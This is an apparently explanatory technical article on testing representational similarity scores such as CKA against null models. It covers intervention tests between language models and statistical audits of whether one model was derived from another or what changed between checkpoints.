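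They simulated the effect of ignoring one source of variation by comparing two models that were equally good over a large pool of images but could differ on the smaller set in the experiment. Tests that allowed only for variation between people gave false positives in up to 60% of cases. The error rate rose with the number of people, because adding people made it easier to detect a difference that existed only for those images. The corrected bootstrap estimated the variation accurately with at least 20 people and 40 images.

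Independently trained copies of an artificial network can take the place of people. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) proposes a similar bootstrap for comparing the performance of training methods, which accounts for variation from both the seeds and the limited test data. This approach is unreliable with only three seeds per task, the number used in the experiments of Park and of Meng and colleagues.

Extra seeds would not make the result apply to other tasks. Schütt and colleagues give the example of a study of finger movements that had no other fingers to generalise to because it included all five. Here, however, the 16 list properties are only a few of the many that mathematicians have defined, and Meng and colleagues chose the pairs for their exact relations. Testing whether related tasks in general produce similar networks would require a broader sample of tasks, including pairs with looser relations.

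## Testing whether similar representations do the same work

All the tests so far compare recorded activations, so they can show that two networks respond to the same inputs in related ways, but not that both networks use what they share. Suppose two networks each have a layer of two units, which respond to the four inputs from earlier with x = (1, 1, −1, −1) and y = (1, −1, 1, −1). The layers are identical, so their CKA is 1. If the first network's output depends only on the x unit and the second's only on the y unit, the outputs are uncorrelated. Shuffling the inputs cannot reveal this, because the difference is in the weights of the next layer.

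### Should a score follow behaviour?

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposes that a similarity score should respond to changes that affect a network's behaviour (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity).

They first tried both requirements on the language model BERT. Two copies pretrained from different random seeds should have similar layers. But under projection-weighted CCA, the two copies' seventh layers were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own network. CKA did much better on this test of specificity.

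To test sensitivity, the researchers deleted principal components from BERT's last layer. These are the directions in which a representation varies, and the researchers deleted the ones that explained the least variance first. They counted the damage as detected once the measured difference from the original representation exceeded the difference between two seeds. They also tracked the accuracy of a probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative, which started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

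| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA reacts so late because it squares the variance of each direction, so the strongest directions largely determine the score. Between a representation and a copy with some directions deleted, CKA equals √(sum of the squared variances kept / sum of all the squared variances). If ten directions have variance 10 each and a hundred have variance 1 each, deleting the hundred weak directions removes half of the variance, but CKA is still √(1,000/1,100), or about 0.95. A probe that relied on one of the weak directions would fall to chance accuracy.

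Ding and colleagues then turned the idea into a benchmark. In each collection of representations, they took the most accurate one as a reference. For the others, they computed the rank correlation between distance from the reference and difference in accuracy from it. The table shows some of the results.

| What varies | Behaviour | CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
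| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
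| Training seed of image classifiers | Corrupted photographs | 0.04 | 0.06 | not computed |

The third row is the most encouraging because the scores partly predicted which models would fail on unusual sentences, even though the models had similar accuracy on ordinary sentences and the researchers recorded activations only on those. In the last three rows, every score was close to useless. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in those cases, and they offer them as a challenge for future scores. So a high similarity score is poor evidence that two separately trained networks will fail on the same unusual inputs.

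### A few displaced points

CKA can also collapse when nothing relevant to behaviour has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a representation and an exact copy, then moved some of the copy's points away from the rest. They derived the value that CKA approaches as the distance grows. If only one point moves, and its activations originally had average length, the value is

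√PR / (m − 1)

where PR is the participation ratio of the original representation and m is the number of inputs. With 10,000 images and a participation ratio of 9, CKA falls towards 0.0003, although 9,999 of the 10,000 rows are still identical.

This is the chance level of CKA that the pairing-shuffle formula gives when one of the two participation ratios is 1. The displaced point comes to dominate the copy's variance, so the copy effectively varies in a single direction. A pairing shuffle could then give no evidence that the two tables are related. The next layer may be unaffected, because its output need not depend on the direction in which the point moved.

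Davari and colleagues tried this on the last hidden layer of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the representations of all the images in one class in a direction that kept the classes as easy to separate as before. CKA between the original and altered representations soon dropped to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier still sorted both with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's representation had a similar effect, but they had to move it much farther.

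They also retrained the classifier to produce whatever CKA values they chose between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all the layers look alike, and to 85.4% when they made them look different. They even made the table of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree or a sword, with an accuracy of at least 85.3%. In the network whose layers looked alike, the training had moved a group of images from one class far away from the rest, as in their theory.

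These networks are artificial, and Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA in general. They advise particular caution when nobody has controlled how a model was produced, as with pretrained models downloaded from the internet.

### The same score with a different division of labour

CKA also doesn't show how a layer distributes information across its units. Suppose a layer in one network has two units with responses √2·x and √2·y, and a layer in another has two units with responses x + y and y − x. The second layer is a rotation of the first, so their CKA is 1, even though each unit in the first layer responds to one distinction between the inputs and each unit in the second responds to a mix of both.

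Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, produced a similar difference by training. They trained 20 small handwritten-digit classifiers in the ordinary way and 20 more with an extra objective that made units with the same preferred digit respond alike, which split the layer into groups of specialized units.

The specialised networks were as similar to ordinary ones as the ordinary ones were to each other, with an average CKA of 0.976 in both cases. RSA and Procrustes showed no significant difference either. But a score that compares distances between units instead of between inputs, using the best match between the two networks' units, fell from 0.958 to 0.502.

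The fall is unsurprising because the extra objective was designed to rearrange the units. The results on how the networks classify digits are more informative. The specialised networks relied on more distinct sets of units for each digit, and units that preferred the same digit had stronger connections.

The specialised and ordinary networks differed much less in behaviour than in internal organisation. On heavily blurred digits, the specialised networks averaged 28.2% accuracy and the ordinary ones 31.8%. This difference was significant overall but not at any single level of blur. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that networks with equal CKA can differ in internal organisation than that they can differ in behaviour. Bertram and colleagues also note that their objective changed both how sharply units respond and how units connect, so they cannot separate the two effects.

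Whether this counts as a failure of CKA depends on the claim being tested. A later layer can undo a rotation, so two networks can distribute a computation differently across their units and still compute the same function. But a high CKA is not evidence that particular units or circuits match.

### Rotating a proposed map

Some claims of similarity include a map between two networks, a matrix W that predicts model B's activations from model A's activations on the same input. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests such maps between small language models from the Pythia family. One of its four settings uses a map from the fourth layer of a model with 70 million parameters to the eighth layer of a model with 160 million.

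The researchers fitted each map on 120 of 240 texts and evaluated it on the other 120, using held-out R² and the CKA between the two models' activations. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average, and negative for worse ones. Their descriptive rule accepted a map if either measure exceeded 0.5.

To create a null, they applied a random rotation after the map. In the four-input example, if both models have units with responses x and y, the correct map leaves the activations unchanged, and its R² is 1. After a quarter turn, the map predicts y for the first unit and −x for the second. The squared errors add up to 16, while the units' squared responses add up to 8, so R² is 1 − 16/8 = −1. CKA between the two models is still 1, because its formula does not contain W. CKA computed on the map's predictions would also stay the same, because rotation does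 not change CKA.

In the experiment, the rotation reduced R² from 0.82 to about −0.96. The table shows medians over the four settings for this null and the others. The last column comes from a separate intervention test.

| Map | Held-out R² | CKA | Accepted by the descriptive rule | Correlation of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| The same map, rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | −0.01 |
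| Fitted after shuffling the pairs | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 |
| Fitted to random numbers with model B's covariance | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 |
| Fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.01 |
| Fitted to an untrained model B | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |

The descriptive rule accepted 12 of the 20 null maps, which follows directly from how the rule works. In three settings, CKA between the two layers was above 0.5, so in each the rule accepted all four nulls that used that same CKA value, however bad their maps were. A rule using R² alone would have accepted two. This is a strong argument against using CKA to confirm a particular map, but not against using it to show that two layers are related, since that claim does not involve a map.

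R² can mislead too. The map fitted on disjoint text was meant to keep the general geometry of the trained models while breaking the link to the input's content, but it still had an R² of 0.65. This may be because a few positions in a text, such as the first token, can have extremely large activations, which a map can predict without capturing anything about the content.

### The intervention test

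The intervention test changes model A's activations, makes the corresponding change in model B and checks whether the two models' predictions change in the same way. For each map, it works as follows:

1. Choose a text, a position in it and a second text, called the donor.
2. In model A, take the difference between the activations for the donor and for the original text. Add it at the chosen position and record how the model's predictions for the next token change.
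3. Multiply the same difference by W, add the result at the same position in model B and record how its predictions change.
4. Repeat this with other donors. For each model, subtract the average change over all donors, which leaves what is specific to each donor.
5. Correlate the remaining changes in the two models. Accept the map if the median correlation is above 0.2.

The researchers made 480 such interventions in each setting, using 12 donors, eight positions and five random seeds, and averaged each one over 16 texts. The test accepted the proposed map in all four settings and rejected all 20 nulls.

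An earlier version of the test shows that interventions also need null models. It replaced the activations at every position with a single average from the donor. This pushed both models towards common words whatever the donor was, so their predictions changed in similar ways even without a real correspondence. A control based on random tokens scored 0.70, while the genuine map scored 0.39. Replacing the activations at only one position removed most of this shared effect, and subtracting the average over donors removes the rest.

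The researchers repeated the experiment on ESM-2, a family of models that predict missing parts of protein sequences. The descriptive rule accepted 12 of 15 nulls, and the intervention test again rejected all of them. The proposed maps had a median R² of 0.47, so a test based on R² alone would have rejected them in at least two of the three settings, even though their effects had a median correlation of 1.00. A map can miss much of the variance in model B's activations and still carry over the part that affects model B's predictions.

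The main weakness of this evidence is that the nulls are easy to beat. A random rotation breaks the correspondence completely, and it also sends much of the change into directions that model B may hardly use. A map could therefore beat these nulls by carrying only coarse information, such as whether the next word is likely to be a noun or a verb. A harder null would be a map fitted after shuffling positions only among those with the same type of next word, like the restricted shuffles within categories. If the proposed map still did better, it would have to carry finer information than this.

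Passing the test is evidence that the matched activations play a similar role in predicting the next token, but it does not establish that the two models share a mechanism. Two good language models make similar predictions for the same text, so activations from the same text can have similar effects on those predictions even if the later layers process them differently. The test also requires both models to have the same output vocabulary, and the language models in the experiment had at most 410 million parameters.

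### When rejecting every null is not enough

The same researchers give an example of a test that rejected every null but did not establish its claim. They trained sparse autoencoders on four Pythia layers. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often name a feature after the tokens that accompany it most strongly.

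A feature passed the descriptive test if some token was more than four times as common as usual when the feature was active. None of the 16 nulls, which included random directions, passed. The researchers then removed the strongest features one at a time to see whether the model became worse specifically at predicting the feature's token. This happened for 45% of the 405 features they could evaluate. The rate was 0.5% for control features that were active about as often and as strongly but belonged to other tokens.

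The names are therefore informative about what the features do, but the intervention didn't support many of them. The other 55% aren't necessarily wrong, because the test could have missed real effects in two of the four layers. In those layers, removing a direction chosen for its effect on the token often had the wrong effect. When the researchers instead activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% passed, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

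### Carrying activations between language models

A more demanding test is to take one model's activations for a question and insert them into another model as it writes. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) did this in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, using small language models of different designs. He first trained a network to convert the source model's activations into the target's. He then compared the converted activations with the target's own activations for 20 new questions. For three pairs of models, the closest match was the correct question 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

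He then gave the target model the one-word prompt "Answer:" and replaced its middle-layer activations at the last position. An insertion counted as a success if the model's output was closer to the source question than to the other 19. As a control, he inserted the activations for a different question. He used ten questions with three random seeds each, for 30 trials per pair.

| Source and target | Correct question inserted | Wrong question inserted |
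|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Only the first pair showed a significant effect, with a p-value of 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs. Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the calculation treats the 30 trials as independent when they involve only ten questions. If the seven successes came from three questions, a test that counted questions rather than trials could not give a p-value below 0.25.

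The successful insertions also carried over little more than the general subject. When given the activations for "What is the square of 9?", the target model wrote about the area of a triangle.

The two failures occurred even though the projected activations matched Mistral's own just as well as they matched Phi-3's, so good retrieval did not guarantee an effect on what the model wrote. But the failures do not show that Mistral cannot use such activations. Cárdenas Piepereit points out that he may have chosen an unsuitable layer, and that the models also differ in size and training. An intervention can fail for technical reasons, so a failure is generally weaker evidence than a success.

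### Similarity scores as a first filter

Similarity scores do often track how models behave. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models on 20 image datasets. They fitted a linear classifier to each model's activations and measured how closely two models' classifiers agreed, including on which images they got wrong. Linear CKA and Procrustes tracked this agreement most closely. Linear regression from one model's activations to the other's, which is common in neuroscience, did only moderately well.

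This is good evidence that CKA reflects what one can read out of a representation, but weaker evidence about how the network itself uses that representation. In the example that opened this section, new classifiers fitted to the two identical layers would agree perfectly, even though the networks' own outputs are unrelated. Bo and colleagues also included untrained models in their comparison, so part of the agreement they found may come from how easy it is to tell trained and untrained models apart.

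A more practical argument for similarity scores is that they take less computation than interventions. The intervention test on Pythia required 480 × 16 = 7,680 altered runs of each model for a single map. Testing all 288 pairs of layers between models with 12 and 24 layers would take about 2.2 million runs of each. Computing similarity scores for the same pairs requires only one set of recorded activations per model. Researchers can therefore use the scores to choose a few promising pairs, then test those with interventions on inputs not used for the selection.

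A filter can also discard real correspondences. In one of the four Pythia settings, CKA was below 0.5, but the proposed map passed the intervention test. Testing the highest-ranked pairs, plus a few low-ranked ones as a check, is safer than excluding everything below a fixed score.

Using a second score also helps, because a few extreme activations can distort CKA. When Cárdenas Piepereit compared Qwen2 with another language model, FLAN-T5, CKA in the middle layers was at most 0.015 for the trained models and at least 0.81 for untrained versions, so a filter based on CKA alone would have ranked the untrained pair higher. He attributes this reversal to a few units with very large activations. Neighbour overlap was higher for the trained models, at 0.18 to 0.30, than for the untrained ones, at no more than 0.06.

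## Auditing whether one model was derived from another

An auditor sometimes needs to know whether the developer of model B started from the weights of model A or trained B independently, because this can determine whether B breaches A's licence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *REEF* that some developers have claimed to train a language model themselves when they had fine-tuned or repackaged someone else's.

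A high CKA score doesn't show that one model was derived from another, because independently trained models can also be alike. A pairing shuffle doesn't show it either. Language models that two companies train from scratch will both respond to what a sentence is about, so the test will reject its null hypothesis even if neither company copied the other. The audit needs a null model in which the two models share no weights but can be as similar as training on similar text makes them.

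### CKA as a fingerprint

REEF uses CKA to recognise derived models. The auditor runs the suspect model and its possible source on the same 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The auditor then computes linear CKA between the two models' activations at layer 18. A high score counts as evidence that the suspect was derived from the source.

With Llama-2-7b as the source, derived models had CKA scores of about 0.997 at this layer, and unrelated models such as Mistral-7b and Qwen-1.5-7b scored about 0.222. The table compares some of the CKA scores with a simpler fingerprint, the cosine similarity between all the weights of the two models.

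| Suspect and possible source | What the suspect's developers did | Cosine of weights | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7b, Llama-2-7b | Fine-tuned on 370 million tokens | 0.9985 | 0.9985 |
| Llemma-7b, Llama-2-7b | Fine-tuned on 700 billion tokens | 0.0098 | 0.9962 |
| Sheared-Llama-1.3b, Llama-2-7b | Removed parts of the network, then trained it further | 0 | 0.9676 |
| FuseLLM-7b, Llama-2-7b | Merged three models | 0.9997 | 0.9996 |
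| FuseLLM-7b, OpenLLaMA-2-7b | Merged three models | 0.0194 | 0.6713 |
| FuseLLM-7b, MPT-7b | Merged three models | 0 | 0.6200 |

CKA clearly works better after long fine-tuning and when the size of the network changes. The last two rows are less convincing. FuseLLM's developers trained it to combine the output distributions of three models, but its weights are almost exactly those of Llama-2-7b. Zhang, Liu and colleagues count its scores of 0.67 and 0.62 with the other two models as successful identifications, although later work found scores this high between unrelated models. Their three scores for another merged model, FuseChat, match those of three pruned models to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

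They sort scores into bands with boundaries at 0.5 and 0.8, but don't derive these boundaries from a null distribution. A fixed boundary is risky because the scores depend on the inputs. The gap between the scores of derived and unrelated models was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. Since derived models scored close to 1, unrelated models must have scored around 0.5 on ToxiGen, which is the lower boundary.

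Zhang, Liu and colleagues also argue that a thief cannot evade REEF, because fine-tuning a copy to lower its CKA with the source ruined the copy as a language model. This is weak evidence, because a less damaging method of evasion may exist. As described earlier, Davari and colleagues changed the CKA values between the layers of an image classifier while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy.

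### Independent models with high scores

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how unusual a high score is. They began with tables of random numbers, using REEF's 200 inputs (m) and 8,192 columns (d). Ordinary CKA was 0.976, as the approximation d/(m + d) predicts, and debiased CKA was 0.001.

High similarity between unrelated models was a bigger problem than this inflation. They next compared seven pretrained language models, none derived from another, from families such as Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Qwen. Debiased CKA ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, with an average of 0.69. When they replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46. Architecture and inputs therefore account for part of the similarity, and training adds to it.

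Tang and colleagues then repeated REEF's procedure with seven base models and the versions their developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. These 14 models form seven related pairs and 84 unrelated ones.

| Average score | CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Related pairs | 0.843 | 0.801 |
| Unrelated pairs | 0.718 | 0.646 |

All 84 unrelated pairs had an ordinary CKA above 0.5, so an auditor who used that value as the threshold would have wrongly flagged every one of them. A threshold high enough to exclude them all would miss some real relations, because some related pairs score lower than some unrelated ones. Even with debiased CKA, the base version of Qwen3-1.7b was more similar to Qwen2.5-7b (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

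These results look very different from the original ones, in which unrelated models scored about 0.2. Nearly all of the original comparisons used Llama-2-7b as the source, and it may be less similar to other models than most are. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) also reports that REEF often flags independent models. Both groups propose rival fingerprints, so they had a reason to look for failures, but a single source model is not enough to establish a general threshold.

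### Choosing the parent from a list

REEF does better when the auditor only needs to rank candidates. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) compared 22 models with documented parents to candidates from a list of 19 possible parents, for a total of 411 comparisons. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 of the 22 models and in the top three for 21. A random pair of a model and its parent scored higher than a random pair from different families 96.8% of the time, and higher than a random non-parent pair of any kind 95.1% of the time.

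This is compatible with the 84 false accusations, because scores can be in roughly the right order even when all of them are above the threshold. Zeng and colleagues' own method, which rewords multiple-choice questions and compares how the models' answer probabilities shift, ranked the parent first in all 22 cases.

In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), REEF did even better, identifying the correct base model for all 48 derived models. Every suspect came from one of only six candidate families. Ranking the candidates always produces a top match, even for a model trained from scratch. Neither experiment measured how often this would lead to a false accusation.

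*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) adds a significance test to the ranking. It tests whether any candidate is more similar to the suspect model than expected, and returns a set of candidates that contains all the true sources with a chosen probability. This guarantee limits how often the method misses a source, but not how many models that are not sources the set includes.

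One could also build a null distribution for CKA from models known to be independent of A. If 19 such models all score lower with A than the suspect does, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. This requires exchangeability, so a suspect that was not derived from A must be as likely as any of the 19 to have the highest score. That assumption would fail if, for example, the suspect was trained on much the same text as A and the 19 were not.

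### Shuffling the hidden units

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to get a null distribution without any other models. The method relies on the numbering of hidden units being arbitrary.

Each block of a Llama model contains a small network called an MLP. It computes

output = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where x is the input, σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each number, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Every hidden unit has a row of incoming weights in G, another row in U and a column of outgoing weights in D. If we move all three together, the unit gets a new number but the output stays the same.

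The test goes as follows:

1. Choose a statistic that compares the two models unit by unit, such as the negative of the distance between their weights.
2. Compute it for models A and B.
3. Put the hidden units of A in a random order, moving the matching rows of G and U and columns of D. This gives a copy of A that computes the same function.
4. Compute the statistic between this copy and B.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 T times and rank the real value among all T + 1. The p-value is its rank from the top divided by T + 1, with ties broken at random.

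Suppose A has three hidden units, each with a single weight, and the weights are 1, 5 and 9. If B is a fine-tuned copy with weights 1.1, 4.8 and 9.2, A's weights are closer to B's in their original order than in any of the other five orders, so the exact p-value is 1/6. With ten units, it could be as low as 1 in 3,628,800.

Now suppose that another developer trains B from scratch and it learns almost the same three weights. They are equally likely to be in any order, such as 4.8, 9.2 and 1.1, so the original order of A will be the closest only one time in six. The test can therefore allow for independent models that have learned the same things, which REEF cannot.

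### When the p-value is exact

The p-value is exact if every reordered copy of A was as likely to result from training as A. This requires two assumptions. First, reordering the hidden units must not change the probability of the random initial weights, which is true of standard initialisation methods. Second, training must not depend on a unit's number, so that starting with the units reordered would have produced the same final model with its units reordered in the same way. Common optimisers such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam satisfy this second assumption. Giving unit 1 a higher learning rate than unit 2 would violate it. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, needs a slightly more general version of the proof.

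The test makes no such assumptions about B. A's developer can therefore trust a small p-value without trusting the developer of B. A large p-value is much less informative, because anyone who copies A can shuffle the hidden units afterwards. The copy will work exactly as before, but the test will no longer detect it.

The null hypothesis treats only the initial weights as random, so two models trained on the same data from different starting weights count as independent. A model trained from scratch on A's outputs, which is called distillation, also counts as independent of A. Reordering A's units would not have changed those outputs, so they contain no information about the order. Detecting distillation requires a different test.

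### Why CKA cannot be the statistic

CKA ignores the order of the units, so every reordered copy of A gets the same score as the original. The ranking therefore provides no evidence about copying.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove the same invariance and correctly present it as an advantage of REEF, since a thief cannot escape detection by shuffling units. But CKA also discards the order of the units, which is the best evidence of copying because independent training would almost never reproduce it. Zhu and colleagues' test gives no meaningful p-value for a statistic based on the models' output probabilities, because that statistic also ignores the order of the units.

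### A faster version

With T = 99 copies, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, and computing the distance for millions of copies of a large model would take too long. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a version that needs no copies. They use either weights or activations to find the one-to-one matching between the units of A and B that makes the matched units most similar. If B came from A, most units in A should match the unit with the same number in B. If the models are independent, every matching is equally likely.

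The statistic is the rank correlation between the units' positions in A and the positions of their partners in B. For independent models with 10,001 units, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 0.01, so a correlation of 0.1 would be ten standard deviations above the mean. Reordering the units of one block doesn't affect the other blocks, so the p-values of different blocks are independent under the null hypothesis. Zhu and colleagues can therefore combine them into a single, more powerful test.

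### Results on open-weight models

They tested 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture whose weights and origins are public. Of the 210 pairs, 69 shared an ancestor and 141 did not. The matching tests gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all 69 related pairs, and the p-values for the other 141 were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. The table shows some comparisons with Llama-2-7b.

| Model | Trained independently? | Distance, 99 copies | Matching by weights | Matching by activations |
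|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7b (first generation) | Yes | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | Yes | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA-7b | Yes | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | No | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama-7b | No | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma-7b | No | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

A null model can reveal that one model was derived from another even when their raw similarity suggests they are unrelated. Llemma descends from Llama-2-7b, but the cosine similarity between their weights was only 0.0098, lower than the 0.0194 between FuseLLM and OpenLLaMA. However, the distance between Llemma's weights and those of Llama-2-7b was smaller than for any of the 99 reordered copies. Zhu and colleagues note that earlier researchers had rejected raw distance as unreliable because related models were sometimes further apart than independent ones.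 They suggest that the comparison with reordered copies corrects for this.

The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, is related to Llama 2. The p-value with Llama-2-70b was below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for Miqu-70B and 0.57 for Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same architecture.

In the most relevant control, Zhu and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models with the same design and training data, varying only the initial weights and the order of the data. After 100 million to 18 billion tokens of training, the matching tests gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.82. Reporting CKA for these models too would have usefully shown how high it can get when two developers follow the same recipe without copying.

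A small p-value can mean that B was derived from A, that A was derived from B, or that both were derived from a third model. An auditor has to use other evidence, such as release dates, to determine which.

### When a developer tries to hide the copying

Zhu and colleagues tested how easily someone could disguise a stolen model by rotating and rescaling the weights of Llama-2-7b in a way that left its outputs unchanged. The matching tests failed to link the altered model to the original, giving p-values of 0.52 and 0.32. HuRef, an earlier fingerprint built from products of weight matrices, also failed. Its scores were at least 0.98 for ordinary fine-tuned models but at most 0.16 for rotated ones, about the same as for independent models.

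They therefore designed a more robust test, which relies on each hidden unit having two sets of incoming weights, G and U. A thief who moves a unit has to move both sets. The auditor matches the units of A and B once by their activations from G and once by their activations from U, then checks whether the two matchings agree. If a thief moves unit 1 to position 3, both matchings will pair unit 1 of A with unit 3 of B, so they still agree.

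This test gave values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all 69 related pairs and for the rotated models, but it no longer has a guarantee. If two independent models both learned a unit that responds to French text, for example, both matchings might pair those two units. The matchings would then agree more often than chance predicts. This doesn't seem to happen often, because the values for the 141 independent pairs were again spread evenly between 0 and 1. That evidence comes from only one architecture, though, and isn't a proof.

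Zhu and colleagues also replaced each of the 32 MLPs in Vicuna, one at a time, with one twice as wide that they had trained from random weights to imitate the original. The value for the replaced MLP was below 10⁻²⁶ every time. As they say, this makes the robust test hard to evade for someone trying to disguise a stolen model. But the new MLPs contained no copied weights, so the test can't distinguish a copied layer from one trained to imitate it.

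The same test can compare single blocks of models of different sizes. Meta says it made Llama-3.2-3B by removing parts of Llama-3.1-8B. The test matched all 28 blocks of the smaller model to blocks in the larger one, and showed that Meta had probably dropped blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29. Zhu and colleagues counted two blocks as a match if the test gave a value below 10⁻⁴. With 896 pairs of blocks, chance would produce about 0.09 false matches if the values behave like p-values.

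Other methods also report p-values. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one, MDIR, which reconstructs the correspondence between two models' weights and can therefore handle reordered units.

Zhang, Xu and Zheng warn that an accuser could also cheat by searching for inputs that make two unrelated models score as similar under HuRef. REEF also doesn't specify which inputs or layer to use, so the auditor should fix both before seeing any scores. Matching by weights avoids the problem because it needs no inputs.

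### Audits without access to the weights

Many companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text, which rules out both REEF and the tests on hidden units. *Stemma* (2026) proposes a test that needs only generated text from the suspect model, along with next-token scores from the source model. The test assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to recognise or filter the test questions.

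*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) applies the logic of the hidden-unit test to the order of the training data. Developers usually shuffle their training examples, and language models tend to remember the later ones better. If model B also does better on the examples that model A saw later, B probably came from A, because an independent model's performance would not depend on A's random order. Reshuffling the recorded order, without retraining either model, shows how strongly B's performance would correlate with A's training order by chance.

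This test requires a record of the order of A's training examples, and it requires that A's developer shuffled them. If the developer saved the easiest texts for the end, every competent model would do better on those texts, and the test would flag them all as derived from A.

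## Auditing what changed between two checkpoints

Before a developer releases a new version of a model, an auditor may want to know what the latest round of training changed inside it. The two checkpoints are known to be related, because fine-tuning starts from the earlier checkpoint's weights. Their CKA is therefore 1 at first and falls as training changes the representations.

A pairing shuffle is nearly useless for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, because almost any such pair will pass. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about who did what to whom in a sentence. In the deeper layers, CKA with the pretrained model fell to between 0.25 and 0.49. This is a large change, but with 1,000 inputs even a debiased CKA of 0.25 would be more than 170 standard deviations above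 the shuffled average. The shuffle can still catch mistakes, since a pair that fails it has probably had its inputs mixed up.

Griffiths and Musolesi call the pretrained model the "null" model, but they mean a reference checkpoint. A single checkpoint provides no distribution of scores, so it can't show whether a score of 0.25 is unusual.

It is more useful to ask whether the two checkpoints differ more or less than comparable checkpoints do. An unusually low CKA might mean that the developer trained the model on something they did not disclose, while a developer who promised to remove a dangerous skill might have changed the model very little if the CKA is unusually high.

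### A robot policy with one skill suppressed

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, audited policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. One policy had learned ten simulated tasks, such as opening the middle drawer of a cabinet. To suppress the drawer skill, they trained a copy of the base model on that task alone, then subtracted the resulting change in its weights, called a task vector, from the weights of the ten-task policy. The edited policy never opened the drawer in 20 trials.

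Wang and colleagues also ran inputs from the drawer task through the original and edited policies and computed linear CKA at 25 layers. It averaged 0.89 and ranged from 0.84 to 0.93, with little difference between early and late layers. They read this as consistent with the edit masking information rather than removing it.

Their measurement covers one skill and one training seed, with activations averaged over each attempt at the task. They recorded neither the number of matched samples nor a shuffled baseline, so they treat the result only as support for their other evidence.

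The missing sample count matters because the chance level of ordinary CKA depends on it. If both representations had a participation ratio of 10, the average CKA after a shuffle would be 10/19, or about 0.53, with 20 samples, but 0.005 with 2,000. A shuffled baseline would show the chance level, but not whether the skill was masked.

For CKA to support the claim of masking, it should be higher than it would be if the skill were absent. Wang and colleagues had already trained a policy suitable for this comparison, using only the other nine tasks. It failed at the drawer in all 20 trials and succeeded at the other tasks 95.6% of the time. If its CKA with the original on drawer inputs were also around 0.89, the auditor could not use the score to tell a masked skill from one the policy never learned. A score that high is quite possible, because other tasks involve the same arm and cabinet. Retraining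 may also lower CKA by itself, so the auditor would need a policy retrained on all ten tasks as well.

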